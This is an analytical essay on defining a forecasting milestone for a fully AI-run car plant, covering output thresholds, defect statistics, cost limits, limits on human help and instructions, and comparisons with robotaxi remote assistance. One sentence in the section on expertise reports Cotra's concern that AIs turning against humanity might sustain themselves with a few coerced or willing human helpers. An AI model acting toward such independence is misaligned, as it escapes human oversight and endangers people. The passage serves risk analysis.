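An existing plant has a record from before the AI took over, which makes comparison easy. But it was designed for people, so an AI would have to deal with awkward spaces and old machines. A new plant is easier to automate, and its engineers can design the car for robots at the same time. At Debrecen, BMW removed 600 metres of wire from the harness and cut the number of fastener types from 3,000 to fewer than 250. Pacheco considers such changes essential for getting close to full automation.

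The milestone should probably allow both new and existing plants. Automation is moving faster in China and in some new plants than in established Western ones, where Pacheco sees spare capacity and little urgency. Requiring an existing plant would make a pass less likely for reasons that have little to do with AI. If the plant is new, the drafter needs to compare it with another plant of similar size that builds similar cars.

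Another choice is between the whole plant and assembly alone. Gartner (2025) predicts that at least one carmaker will achieve fully automated vehicle assembly by 2030. An assembly-only milestone concentrates on the hardest physical work and gives the resolver only one building to inspect. A company would also meet it sooner, since it could keep its staff in every other building. The wording still matters, because Automotive Manufacturing Solutions reports the same forecast as one carmaker having a fully automated assembly *line*, which might be one of several in a plant.

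A whole-plant milestone adds the problem of keeping all the stages working together. It requires little extra robotic dexterity, because machines already do most of the work in the added stages. A fault in the paint shop can leave the assembly line without bodies, and the AI has to decide whether to slow down, change the order of cars or hold back a delivery of seats. Coordinating the stages is relevant to the claim that AI can run a complicated physical business, so the running example covers everything from sheet metal to finished car.

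Even a milestone that covers a whole plant must define which work the plant has to do itself, or that work can be moved to suppliers. S&P Global quotes a description of a plant in Hambach, France, that outsourced much of its sub-assembly work. The plant's own labour costs stayed low, but the costs reappeared elsewhere in its accounts, and a visitor could see the shift by comparing the assembly building with the suppliers' buildings next door. An AI-run plant could do the same by buying complete cabins with the harness, dashboard and seats already installed.

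The definition should list the operations that the comparison plant does itself and count them as part of the task wherever they happen. If the comparison plant fits its own harnesses and a supplier fits them for the AI-run plant, the supplier's building falls inside the boundary. Banning bought modules would be too strict, because ordinary plants buy seats and many other parts.

A changeover is the switch of a production line to a new model or variant. Leaving changeovers out of the test makes it shorter and easier to compare with ordinary production. However, Hall 54 ran into trouble largely because the cars changed, and a test with a single, fixed model would not have revealed this problem. Changeovers are also a normal part of car production. Volkswagen Group's *Annual Report 2025* counts 46 vehicle start-ups that year in a network with 67 vehicle plants, and 20 of them were upgrades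 or derivatives of existing products.

In the running example, the plant has to introduce one variant during the test that needs changes at several stations, such as a different battery, dashboard and set of seats. The AI learns the details only after the test has started, so the engineers can't program the whole change into the line beforehand. Requiring an entirely new model would be too much, because launching one can involve years of design and new machinery.

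It is harder to decide whether the milestone should include purchasing, hiring contractors and finance. Including them brings it closer to a test of running a business, and an AI that orders the wrong parts can stop a plant, just as a broken robot can. But large carmakers share much of this work between plants, so it is hard to say how much of it belongs to any one plant. The law also requires a person to sign some contracts and accounts, however capable the AI is.

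The milestone could require the AI to make the decisions that affect production from day to day. The AI would order parts under existing contracts, chase late deliveries and decide when to call a repair firm. The company could still negotiate long-term supply contracts, arrange loans and file its accounts. If the AI calls in a repair firm, the decision counts as the AI's work, but the technician's hours count as human help.

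### What counts as a car

The milestone also needs to define "car". A golf cart has wheels, seats and a motor, but it would be much easier to build without people, as would a very light city vehicle that some countries don't legally class as a car. The simplest rule is that the vehicle must be approved as a passenger car for public roads, including motorways, in the country where the company sells it.

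The milestone should also require that customers buy the cars. Otherwise, a plant could qualify by building 30,000 cars that nobody wants and scrapping them later. The drafter could require that at least 90% of the cars be sold within six months of the end of the test, on normal warranty terms, to buyers who have no connection with the manufacturer. The remaining 10% leaves a margin for test cars, transport damage and slow sales. The question's closing date has to allow for those six months.

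A road-legal car can still be unusually simple. Jürgens explains that Tesla offers few hardware variants and sells differences in software instead, which makes automation easier. A company may fairly choose a car like this, because real customers buy such cars. But if the AI-run plant builds one version in one colour while the comparison plant handles thousands of combinations, we learn little about how well the AI performs by comparing their output. The two plants' cars should therefore be in the same price class, and the AI-run plant should build at least several variants in the order that customers request them.

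### Turning adequacy, parity and supremacy into output

Cotra's thresholds, from Planned Obsolescence, describe how removing all the people would change output. Adequacy means output would fall by less than 100%, parity means it would fall by less than if the AIs were removed instead, and supremacy means it would rise. She points out that in agriculture the loss would still be 100%. Tractors and harvesters greatly increase what farmers produce, but without any human work they would sit idle.

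To apply this to a plant, a drafter has to compare three amounts of output: what people and ordinary machines produce without AI, what people and AI produce together, and what the AI-run plant produces with no people beyond those the human help budget allows.

Suppose the comparison plant can build 150,000 cars a year with people and ordinary machines, which is Debrecen's planned capacity, and 160,000 if AI helps them. In three months that makes 37,500 and 40,000 cars. The thresholds are then as follows:

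| Threshold | What the AI-run plant has to do | Cars in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Build something | At least 1 |
| Loss of no more than 25% | Stay within a quarter of what people and AI build together | At least 30,000 |
| Parity | Build more than people do without AI | More than 37,500 |
| Supremacy | Build more than people and AI do together | More than 40,000 |

The 25% figure comes from Cotra's definition of full automation of AI research, which requires that progress slow by less than 25% if the leading company fired all its technical staff. She calls the number arbitrary and thinks of it as somewhat beyond parity. In this car plant, however, it falls short of parity, because the plant would still have its presses and welding robots without AI and so would lose little output. If "removing the AIs" meant removing every machine, people could build hardly any cars, and a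 plant would reach parity almost as soon as it reached adequacy.

Adequacy is a poor pass mark. Planned Obsolescence points out that adequacy in AI research will be hard to notice when it first arrives, because no one would bother to hand the work over to AIs that can barely do it. The same is true of a car plant, unless somebody wants publicity. Supremacy is too strict. A plant that built 95% as many cars as a normally staffed one, with hardly any people, would be astonishing but would still fail the supremacy test.

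The running example therefore requires 30,000 cars in three months, which is 80% of what the staffed plant builds without AI. The drafter should specify both the number and the percentage. Otherwise, an enormous plant could pass by building 30,000 cars while running far below its normal rate, or a workshop that normally makes ten sports cars a month could pass by making eight. A smaller plant can still qualify by running for longer, as long as it maintains 80% of the normal rate for a plant of its size.

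The comparison plant's normal output should be its average over the previous year or two, including stoppages. Using the line's top speed would compare the AI with a plant that never breaks down. When demand is weak, a staffed plant may run slowly, which would make 80% of its output too easy to reach. The minimum of 30,000 cars partly guards against that.

### Defects, the rule of three and the length of the test

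A plant could also reach the required output by letting bad cars through. For common faults, such as scratches or badly fitting trim, the drafter can compare the AI-run plant's rate with the staffed plant's. If 10% of the staffed plant's cars need repairs after they leave the line, the AI-run plant might have to stay below 11%. With 30,000 cars from each plant, a difference of one percentage point is very unlikely to be due to chance.

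Critical failures need a different approach because they are rare. These are production defects that could cause serious injury, such as a loose steering joint or an unconnected airbag. Even if the AI-run plant builds 30,000 cars without one, the true failure rate could still be above zero, since the result may be due to luck.

The rule of three gives a limit on how lucky it could plausibly have been. If each car has a probability *p* of a critical failure, and the cars are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* cars is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

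(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 30,000 cars, that is 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance.

Even with a perfect record, this bound of 1 in 10,000 would allow a plant that builds 150,000 cars a year to send out 15 dangerous ones. But it is a demanding level for AI in the physical world, equivalent to getting 99.99% of cases right. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it was really hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

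A rule of no critical failures also rejects some good plants:

| True failure rate | Chance of 30,000 cars without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |

So a plant with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would fail about a quarter of the time. Before requiring zero failures, the drafter should find out how often staffed plants make such mistakes. If they average one in 30,000 cars, most staffed plants would fail too. Allowing one failure would be fairer, but the upper bound would then rise to about 1 in 6,300. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 with one failure allowed, the plant would have to build about 47,000 cars.

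The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but in a factory they often aren't. One badly adjusted robot can leave the same weak weld in 400 cars in a row. A run of 30,000 cars without a failure may therefore show only that a few hundred machine settings were right, which is another reason to include a changeover. The company also has to name the start of the test in advance, because the rule of three would not apply if it could run the plant for two years and then pick the best three months.

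Some failures affect the whole plant, and for these the number of days matters more than the number of cars. If the plant runs for 90 days without a breakdown that stops all production, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/90 on the daily rate of such breakdowns, or one every 30 days. Building more cars per day wouldn't lower this bound, but a full year without a breakdown would lower it to about one every 120 days. A full year would also include summer heat, winter deliveries and more worn-out parts.

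A year-long test would give better evidence, but fewer companies would risk it, and forecasters would wait longer for an answer. Three months seems a reasonable minimum because it gives the AI time to face the results of its own decisions, such as putting off maintenance in the second week. The test should run without a break, apart from weekends and holidays when the comparison plant also closes. Otherwise a company could pause the test whenever something went wrong and send in a crew to fix it.

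### How much the cars may cost

Without a cost limit, a company could meet the milestone by keeping three spare robots for every working one. The most useful measure is conversion cost, the amount a plant spends to turn parts into cars. It includes labour, energy, rent, maintenance and depreciation of the machines. For an AI-run plant, it should also include the AI's computing.

Schmidt, Hirsch and Wong, in *Why Automakers Need To Focus On Labor Cost Per Vehicle*, compared more than 250 assembly plants. Labour typically makes up 65% to 70% of conversion cost. In 2024, labour cost per car averaged $585 for Chinese manufacturers, $1,341 for mainstream manufacturers in the US and $3,307 for German premium brands. If labour is two-thirds of conversion cost, the total for an American plant would be about $2,000 per car. An AI-run plant that used almost no labour could spend about three times as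 much on everything else and still match that total.

The incentive to remove the workers therefore also varies a lot. A Chinese manufacturer can save at most about $585 per car, while a German premium brand could save more than five times as much.

The milestone must name a specific comparison plant, because costs vary even within one company. osna.fm's *VW Internal Cuts Leave German Production Sites Cheaper Than Porsche's Premium Strongholds* cites estimates from the magazine Der Spiegel that Volkswagen's factory costs for 2025 were just under €4,500 per car in Zwickau and about €1,000 more in Emden. If a milestone allowed costs up to 120% of those at "a typical Volkswagen plant", the limit could be about €5,400 or €6,600 per car, depending on which plant the resolver picked.

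Costs also change quickly. According to Volkswagen Group's *Future Plan*, German vehicle plants with clearly defined targets cut their factory costs by more than 20% in 2025. A limit based on 2024 costs would have been out of date a year later. The comparison should use the same months as the test, or the most recent year with published accounts.

The right cost limit depends on the purpose. For a forecast about jobs or the car industry, the AI-run plant should cost no more than the staffed one, since otherwise few companies would copy it. For a claim about what AI can do, a limit of 150% of the staffed plant's cost is strict enough. But a cost limit won't stop a company determined to stage a publicity stunt. At $2,000 per car, an extra 50% on 30,000 cars comes to $30 million, which a large carmaker could easily spend on advertising. Preventing stunts therefore depends mostly on the required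 output and the limits on human help.

### Requiring the AI to make the decisions

A plant could meet all these thresholds with very little AI. In 1951 Ford opened an engine plant in Cleveland with an automatic line for cylinder blocks. The line was nearly 400 metres long and carried out hundreds of operations, but it needed just one supervisor and two maintenance workers. Its machines moved each block between stations and repeated fixed movements. A whole car plant built this way would rely on its engineers' thinking rather than an AI's.

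*Agent Manufacturing*, a preprint from May 2026, offers one test for the difference. Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, is interested in plants whose main means of coordination is reasoning by AI agents built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. To qualify, a plant has to meet six conditions:

- The system accepts goals in ordinary language or another open form, without a fixed list of permitted requests.
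- It breaks these goals into plans that reach further ahead than any control program already in the plant.
- Its agents can use machines, software and other agents as tools, including tools that they weren't specifically trained on.
- The agents settle how to divide work by negotiating with one another, and don't rely only on a central schedule.
- They remember earlier events and change their behaviour accordingly.
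- People can override the system, receive difficult cases from it and audit it.

Zhang gives an example of a system that fails. A plant adds a language model to its production software, and the model translates each of a manager's plain-English requests into one of a fixed set of actions that programmers wrote in advance. This system fails the condition on open goals and probably the one on planning.

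Older factory software could let machines bid for jobs, but only within a fixed procedure, because its designers had decided what a bid was and what the machines could bid for. Zhang's alternative is an agent that can change the procedure, for example by finding a way around a tool that has failed in a new way. Where a conventional alarm would only report that a moulded part was out of range, an agent in one imagined case detects that the part's dimensions are drifting. From similar past drifts, it infers that the mould's temperature may have been unstable since the cooling unit was serviced a week earlier, and it asks a maintenance agent to check.

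The factory milestone doesn't need all six conditions. The ones on open goals, planning, tools and memory are the most relevant. Requiring negotiation would exclude a single AI that made every decision itself, even if it ran the plant just as well. Requiring foundation models could exclude a future AI with a different design, and Zhang accepts that industrial coordination may need such a design. The condition on human control is sensible for safety, but whenever people use that control, it has to count as helping the AI.

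In *AI Autonomous Governance Factory*, Wei makes a similar distinction between lights-out and autonomous factories. A lights-out factory runs with no workers on the production floor, but people still set the rules beforehand and deal with exceptions. An autonomous factory would have to schedule production, improve its processes and handle anomalies itself. Wei also wants the AI to govern its own objectives and limits. The AI running the car plant doesn't need to do that, because the company can tell it what to build and what it must never do.

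Terms like "open goals" still leave a resolver with much discretion, so the milestone should list the decisions the AI has to make. In the running example, the AI has to set the order in which the plant builds cars, decide what to do when a machine fails, assign repairs, reorder parts, hold back cars that may be unsafe and plan the changeover. Ordinary control software may still move the robot arms and stop a press when something gets in the way. These actions need fast, predictable responses, so a language model would be a poor choice for them.

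Cotra's idea of removing the AI also offers a simple way to check whether it was running the plant. After the three months, the company switches off the AI that makes these decisions and keeps the same small number of people. If the plant goes on building cars at the same rate for several weeks, through breakdowns and changes in orders, the AI probably wasn't running it. A few hours wouldn't be enough, because a well-designed line can keep going until something breaks.

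## Limiting human help

The staffed plant in the running example would use about 900,000 hours of labour to build 30,000 cars. The human help budget for the AI-run plant has to cover everyone whose work keeps the plant going during the test, wherever they work and whoever employs them. Otherwise a company could hide labour in a control room or at another firm. Anything people tell the AI before the test begins counts towards the instruction limit instead.

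### Kinds of help and how to count them

An intervention is one act by a person during the test that changes what the factory or the AI does. The plant should record both the number of interventions and the hours of help, because help can take many hours but involve few interventions, or the reverse.

| Kind of help | Example | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work | A worker frees a jammed seat | The worker's whole shift, including waiting |
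| Teleoperation (control of a robot by a person at a distance) | An operator guides a robot hand around a cable | All time logged in or on standby |
| Answers to the AI's questions | The AI asks whether a scratch is acceptable | Time spent reading and answering, and the number of answers |
| Repair by contractors | The robot's maker sends someone to replace a motor | Hours on site, remote diagnosis and any standby the plant pays for |
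| Safety supervision | A guard watches the cameras, ready to stop the line | The guard's whole shift, even if nothing happens |
| Approvals | A manager signs off a restart of the paint shop | Time spent, and how many requests the manager changed or refused |
| Software changes | An engineer corrects the AI's inspection program | The hours of everyone who writes, tests or installs the change |

Whether a plant passes can depend on whether the resolver counts the time helpers spend waiting. Suppose a line has 200 robot stations and each one needs a person 1% of the time. On average two stations need help at any moment, but sometimes several do. If the problems are independent, five people can keep up about 98% of the time. A staffed line with one worker at each station would need 200 people, so the AI-run line uses 2.5% of that labour if the resolver counts whole shifts, but 1% if only the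 minutes spent helping robots count. Counting whole shifts is better because the line couldn't run for long without those five people.

Human help is easier to limit in a factory than in the wider economy. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee points out that if robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be at that mine to do the rest. In a car plant, the stations are close together, so a few people can serve all of them.

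Contractors' work is harder to count because much of it happens off site. Lee suggests that an AI that needed only a thousand humanoid robots could use ones that broke down every week, as long as it kept repairing or replacing them. A carmaker could similarly send truckloads of worn-out robots to a workshop each night and get working ones back in the morning. If the comparison plant's own staff do such repairs, the hours worked at the workshop should count too.

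Approvals take little time but can give the AI a lot of guidance. If the AI submits five plans and the manager refuses the first four, the manager has more or less chosen the plan. Each refusal or change should therefore count as an intervention. A plain approval need not, although the time the manager spends on it still counts. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which an action that needs permission waits until the system has recorded the approval. The system also keeps the proposal and the evidence for it, so a resolver could see what the manager knew at the time.

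Software changes are probably the easiest way to cheat. If 50 engineers spend the three months watching the AI and correcting its mistakes, they work about 25,000 hours without entering the plant. Even one engineer who spends an afternoon correcting a welding program might save thousands of cars. The AI should be free to rewrite its own programs, but any change that people make should count as an intervention. Counting the whole staff of the company that develops the underlying model would be impractical, so the plant should put off that company's general updates until the test is over.

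The hours counted for the comparison plant have to cover the same kinds of work as those counted for the AI-run plant. Otherwise the hours of cleaners, guards and visiting technicians at the AI-run plant might count against a budget based only on the people who assemble cars.

### How much help 1% allows

Take a plant that makes 200,000 cars a year at 20 hours per vehicle, which is leaner than the comparison plant in the running example. A budget of 1% works out as follows:

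- Normal labour: 200,000 × 20 = 4,000,000 hours
- Human help budget: 1% of 4,000,000 = 40,000 hours
- Full-time people, at 2,000 hours a year each: 40,000 ÷ 2,000 = 20
- Time per car: 40,000 × 60 ÷ 200,000 = 12 minutes

Twenty people working a total of 40,000 hours a year could fill only four to five positions around the clock, since each position takes 8,760 hours. The four or five people on duty at any time would have to do all the repairs, answer all the AI's questions and watch for fires in a plant that normally employs about 2,000 people.

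In the running example, 1% of 900,000 hours is 9,000 hours. That is 18 minutes per car, because the comparison plant uses more labour per car. Other budgets would lead to very different plants:

| Budget | Hours in three months | Full-time people | Time per car | People present around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 180 | 3 hours | About 42 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 18 | 18 minutes | About 4 |
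| 0.1% | 900 | About 2 | 1.8 minutes | Less than 1 |

The 1% limit is somewhat arbitrary, but it leaves room for emergencies and a few awkward jobs without leaving enough people to run the plant in the ordinary way. A 10% limit would let a company keep a sizeable maintenance department and a room full of remote operators, while a 0.1% limit would be too low to keep even one person in the building at all times.

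A percentage limit is harder for small plants to meet. If a plant makes 20,000 cars a year at 20 hours of labor each, a 1% limit would allow only 4,000 hours of human help a year, less than half the hours needed to staff one position around the clock. If the law requires someone to be present at all times, that plant would fail however good its AI was, while a plant ten times as large could pass with the same AI.

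### Four measures and how to game them

Hours are only one way to measure help. Jack Morris (2025), in *Please Stop Talking About AGI*, argues that people should stop guessing when AGI will arrive and instead measure how much human input each unit of useful AI output needs. His model is the self-driving car industry, where people began to talk about miles per intervention after many predictions of full autonomy had failed. There are at least four similar measures for car factories.

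| Measure | What it is good for | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| People on site | A visitor can check it quickly | Move the staff to a remote control room, or bring in repair crews while the visitor is away |
| Hours per vehicle | It combines all kinds of labour | Leave out standby time, call the helpers researchers, or buy parts with more of the work already done |
| Interventions per thousand cars | It shows how often the AI gets stuck | Record a whole shift of help as one intervention, or scrap a car instead of asking for help |
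| Longest run without help | It shows what the plant can do alone | Service every machine beforehand, then report the best stretch of the year |

These measures can rank two plants in opposite orders. Suppose Plants A and B each build 30,000 cars in 90 days. Plant A has nobody on site, but 40 remote operators are on duty at all times, in 12-hour shifts. The company records each operator's shift as one intervention. Plant B has four technicians on site around the clock and no other help. They step in 12,000 times, and the company records each occasion as one intervention.

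| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| People on site | 0 | 4 |
| Recorded interventions per thousand cars | 240 | 400 |
| Hours per vehicle | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| Share of the staffed plant's 900,000 hours | 9.6% | 0.96% |

Plant A looks more autonomous on the first two measures, even though it uses ten times as much human labour per car. The criteria could prevent this by counting a new intervention each time the operator turns to a different problem during a remote session.

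The longest run without help is misleading for a different reason, since even a mediocre plant will have a lucky stretch if it runs long enough. If interventions happen at random, with an average gap of *m* hours, then the longest of *n* gaps will be about

*m* × (ln *n* + 0.58)

on average. A plant that needs help every 10 hours will have about 216 gaps in 90 days, so its longest run should be about 60 hours. Over a full year this rises to about 74 hours, although the plant is no better. A company could truthfully advertise "three days without human help" for a plant that needs help more than twice a day.

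The resolver can avoid this by choosing the period in advance. With a 72-hour window, a plant that needs help every 10 hours on average has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of running the whole time without help, while a plant that needs help once a month has about a 90% chance. This test would suit a strict version of the milestone, but Plant B would fail it even though it uses less than 1% of normal labour.

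Hours per vehicle should be the main measure, because moving people or changing their job titles doesn't reduce it if the definition is broad enough. The intervention record is still useful because it shows whether people spent their 9,000 hours waiting beside working machines or stepping in to help the AI every few minutes.

### What happened with driverless cars

Driverless cars have already raised most of these problems. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated driving into six levels. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, and at Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 the car handles both, but the person has to keep watching. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, and a person must take over when it asks. A Level 4 car can drive without anyone ready to take over, but only in specified conditions, such as certain roads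 and weather. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, operates at Level 4, but what this means depends on the domain. Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that the company pulled its cars from US freeways in November 2026 after a ban in California and called the restriction temporary. Its cars could still be Level 4 on a smaller set of roads. An AI-run plant could also shrink its domain, for example by dropping a variant whose wiring harness the robots keep failing to install. To prevent this, the company running the plant should specify the mix of cars before the test and stick to it.

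The levels also don't limit the number of people who support the cars. For a long time the best-known public figures on human help came from California's disengagement reports. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) describes a disengagement as a safety driver taking control because of a technical failure or other concern. Companies testing in the state reported more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. But the reports leave out tests in simulation, on private roads and in other states, and companies don't have to report disengagements when they run a service under a deployment permit. The department says the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

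The number of human interventions reported can depend heavily on how an intervention is defined. According to a February letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), a former Waymo remote operator said in 2021 that he had to intervene around 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements for all of 2020, over more than 600,000 miles. The gap is unexplained, but the operator and the company may have been counting different things, since the official definition of a disengagement refers to a safety driver, not a remote operator.

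California has since moved towards counting events that don't depend on whether someone decides to step in. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, cars that get stuck and hard braking among the things companies must now report. The department's proposal defined hard braking to the half-second. A factory could similarly report every unplanned stop longer than, say, five minutes, and every car it scrapped. Otherwise a company could improve its intervention rate by telling staff not to step in when a robot is ruining parts.

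### Remote assistance at Waymo and Tesla

Robotaxi companies distinguish remote assistance, in which a person gives the car information or advice, from remote driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents don't watch cars continuously. A car sends a question, an agent may suggest an answer, and the car decides whether to use it. The agent might check whether a passenger has left the car, or propose a path around an obstacle. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey adds that the cars settle the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. Waymo's agents can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 the company had used this tool only in training.

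Tesla allows more human help. Its letter describes operators who can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and reboot its systems. As a last resort, they can take direct control when the car is moving at no more than 2 miles an hour, and then drive it at up to 10. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that one of Tesla's crash filings to the federal road safety agency is formally classified as a remote operator collision. In a factory, direct control like this would be teleoperation, even if it lasted only a few seconds.

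Advice can matter as much as control, though. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The car was free to reject the advice. If an AI in a car plant asks whether a batch of brake parts is safe and a person replies "yes", the person has helped to make that decision, even if the AI carries it out.

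In February 2026, Waymo's remote agents worked about 4% as many hours as human drivers would have needed to cover the same distance, by a rough estimate based on the company's figures. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, which adds up to about 11,760 hours of work a week. Each week the cars gave over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles, so agents worked about 1.8 minutes per ride. If human drivers averaged 15 miles an hour, including stops, they would need about 267,000 hours to drive that far.

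By this estimate, Waymo would exceed a 1% budget on remote assistance alone. The company writes that the agents are a small part of the staff who support its cars, alongside mechanics, electricians, cleaners and security guards. But if the budget counted only the time agents spent answering questions, and that was a tenth of their shifts, the share would fall to 0.4%, which is within the budget. Waymo hasn't published how much of their shifts agents spend answering questions.

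The same estimate isn't possible for Tesla, which named the two cities where its operators work but not how many it employs. In the second quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars averaged 3.9 million miles a week with only riders aboard, while Tesla's cars drove 558,000 miles without a safety monitor inside in the company's best week (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). These figures show how far the cars drove without staff inside, but not how often someone elsewhere helped. Counting "people on site" at a factory has the same limitation.

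All seven companies that Markey's office asked refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo called the number a trade secret, and May Mobility objected that such figures aren't standardised and could mislead. Yet several of the companies keep detailed records. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, starts recording as soon as a specialist opens the remote assistance software and links the session to that person. The factory milestone should require the company to agree, before the test starts, to give the resolver this kind of record, since it might be reluctant to do so after a bad month.

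### Why zero is a poor limit

With a limit of zero, the test would end if a person picked up a dropped bolt. Human help would also still have to be tracked, because a resolver would have to prove that nobody had given any in three months.

A deeper problem is that the date of full automation can depend on a staffing decision. In a thought experiment called the Hilda scenario, Hilda is the last person still involved in making films. She might have an unusual talent for writing prompts that produce good special effects, and she costs the studio very little. The studio keeps her as long as she is worth her salary, so film-making doesn't become "fully automated" until someone decides to let her go.

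A car plant might employ a worker who is good at hearing when a press is about to fail. If she costs $60,000 a year and the plant builds 200,000 cars a year, she adds 30 cents to the cost of each car. Developing a machine to replace her could easily cost more than it saved, so she might stay for decades after robots had taken over everything else. If the milestone allowed no human help, a forecaster who had been right about AI would still be judged wrong.

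Morris leaves open whether the human input needed per unit of AI output will fall to zero or level off above it. A forecaster can use a 1% budget without knowing which, because a plant would pass whether its human input levelled off at 0.3% or kept falling.

The law may also require human staff. California now requires driverless car companies to answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, and it sets licensing and training requirements for remote staff. Companies therefore have a reason to keep people on duty even if their cars never need advice. Car plants have paint solvents, high-voltage batteries and heavy presses, so safety rules may well require a qualified person on site. If the milestone allowed no human help, forecasters would then partly be predicting when governments will change their rules.

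One solution is to leave legally required positions out of the budget, but only if the people in them do nothing else for the plant. Otherwise, a company might appoint a "fire warden" who spends the day freeing jammed robots. If the warden helps with production even once during a shift, the whole shift should count. A simpler alternative is to count everyone and accept that one round-the-clock position uses 2,160 of the 9,000 hours in the running example.

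### Expertise and labour

A limit on total hours counts an hour of sweeping the same as an hour of engineering. Whether that is acceptable depends on the milestone's purpose, as the example of workers who follow an AI's instructions through earpieces shows. Cotra asks whether a thousand such workers could sustain an AI population, but Lee thinks it would take tens of millions.

Suppose that 300 people work full-time in a car plant under this arrangement for three months, for a total of 150,000 hours, or about 17% of the staffed plant's labour. The plant would meet a limit on human expertise, because the AI decides everything, but it would far exceed a 1% limit on human labour. Now suppose that six senior engineers make every decision about scheduling, repairs and quality, while robots do all the physical work. The engineers work only 3,000 hours, or 0.33%, so the plant meets the limit on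 labour, but it shouldn't count as reaching the milestone because the AI isn't running it.

The running example therefore needs a smaller limit within the 9,000 hours. It might allow people to spend at most 900 of those hours answering questions, reviewing the AI's plans and changing its software. That is 10 hours a day over 90 days, which is enough to deal with a few serious problems but not to manage the plant. Time spent waiting to do these jobs would count only towards the 9,000.

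To classify an hour of human help as labour or expertise, the resolver should ask whether the person decided what to do or only did it. Job titles are a poor guide. An electrician who replaces a cable exactly as the AI instructs is supplying labour, even if the work requires qualifications. If a cleaner tells the AI that a strange noise is coming from the third bearing, that counts as expertise.

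For some purposes the number of people matters more than their skills. Cotra worries about AI systems that turn against humanity. She argues that if AIs needed only hundreds or thousands of people to survive, a small group who had been coerced or had chosen to help might be enough. Someone with this concern would want to count the earpiece workers as well as their hours.

### Autonomy levels for industrial agents

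Ren and colleagues propose five levels for factories, similar to the SAE levels. The levels describe what an industrial agent (an AI system that plans and carries out industrial work) can do and what it leaves to people.

| Level | What the agent does | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool assistance | Finds documents, makes calculations and writes reports on request | Setting goals, choosing the main steps and making the final decisions |
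| 2. Task execution | Completes well-defined tasks, such as routine fault diagnosis | Handling anything outside the set limits |
| 3. Scenario expert | Plans and adjusts work in one area, such as maintenance or scheduling | Usually, confirming decisions that affect safety or have serious consequences |
| 4. Cross-process autonomy | Coordinates several processes, machines and information systems | Supervising major failures, high-risk operations and situations beyond its authority |
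| 5. Self-evolution | Improves its own knowledge, skills and strategies from experience | Governing and checking how it changes, within safety limits |

The factory milestone requires an agent at about Level 4, since the AI has to coordinate the whole plant. It also requires a little of Level 5, because the AI has to learn from its mistakes over three months. The AI doesn't need to redesign itself, and a company could reasonably forbid that.

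The levels help in deciding which approvals to allow. A plant could still be at Level 4 if a person confirmed the restart of a press after an accident, but someone who confirmed every daily schedule would be doing the AI's job. But Ren and colleagues don't limit human hours at any level, so "supervising major failures" could mean one engineer on call or fifty people in a control room. The plant whose workers follow instructions through earpieces could probably also reach Level 4, because its AI would coordinate every process and use people where another plant would use robots.

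## Limiting the instructions

The instruction limit is meant to stop people from doing most of the AI's thinking in advance. Suppose forty engineers spend two years writing down what to do about every fault their plant has ever had, and an AI then looks up each new fault and follows the entry. The plant might well stay within 9,000 hours of human help over three months, because the engineers' earlier work would not count toward that total.

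Without a limit on instructions, a company could pass the milestone by telling the AI precisely how to run the factory. The same problem arises whenever people judge a machine's intelligence by its results. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a task is little evidence of intelligence by itself, because experimenters with unlimited training data or prior knowledge can produce as much skill as they like. If a program plays chess well, the intelligence may belong mostly to the researchers who wrote it. Chollet quotes Friedberg, who pointed out in 1958 that people could get a machine to do something like direct an organisation in two ways. They could turn the activity into a science so exact that they could tell the machine precisely how to do it, or they could build a machine that does "things without being told precisely how". The milestone is about the second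 kind of machine.

### Why the limit can't be zero

A limit of zero words is impossible to meet, because the person always has to convey what to make. *The Start Button Problem* illustrates this with an automated car plant that starts when someone presses a button. The instruction is easy to miss when the plant can only make cars, because pressing the button amounts to asking for one. In a variant where the plant can make any object, the person also has to name the object.

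If a plant seems to need only a button press, its builders have put the rest of the instructions somewhere else, such as in the machines or the control software. A limit of zero words would therefore favour the company whose engineers had prepared the most. A sensible limit counts instructions wherever people can leave them, and allows enough words for the owner to explain what they want.

*The Start Button Problem* also uses the button to argue that an AI system isn't really an agent, because it can't act until somebody activates it. The milestone doesn't depend on whether that argument is right, and owners tell human plant managers what to make too.

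### Words, tokens and bits

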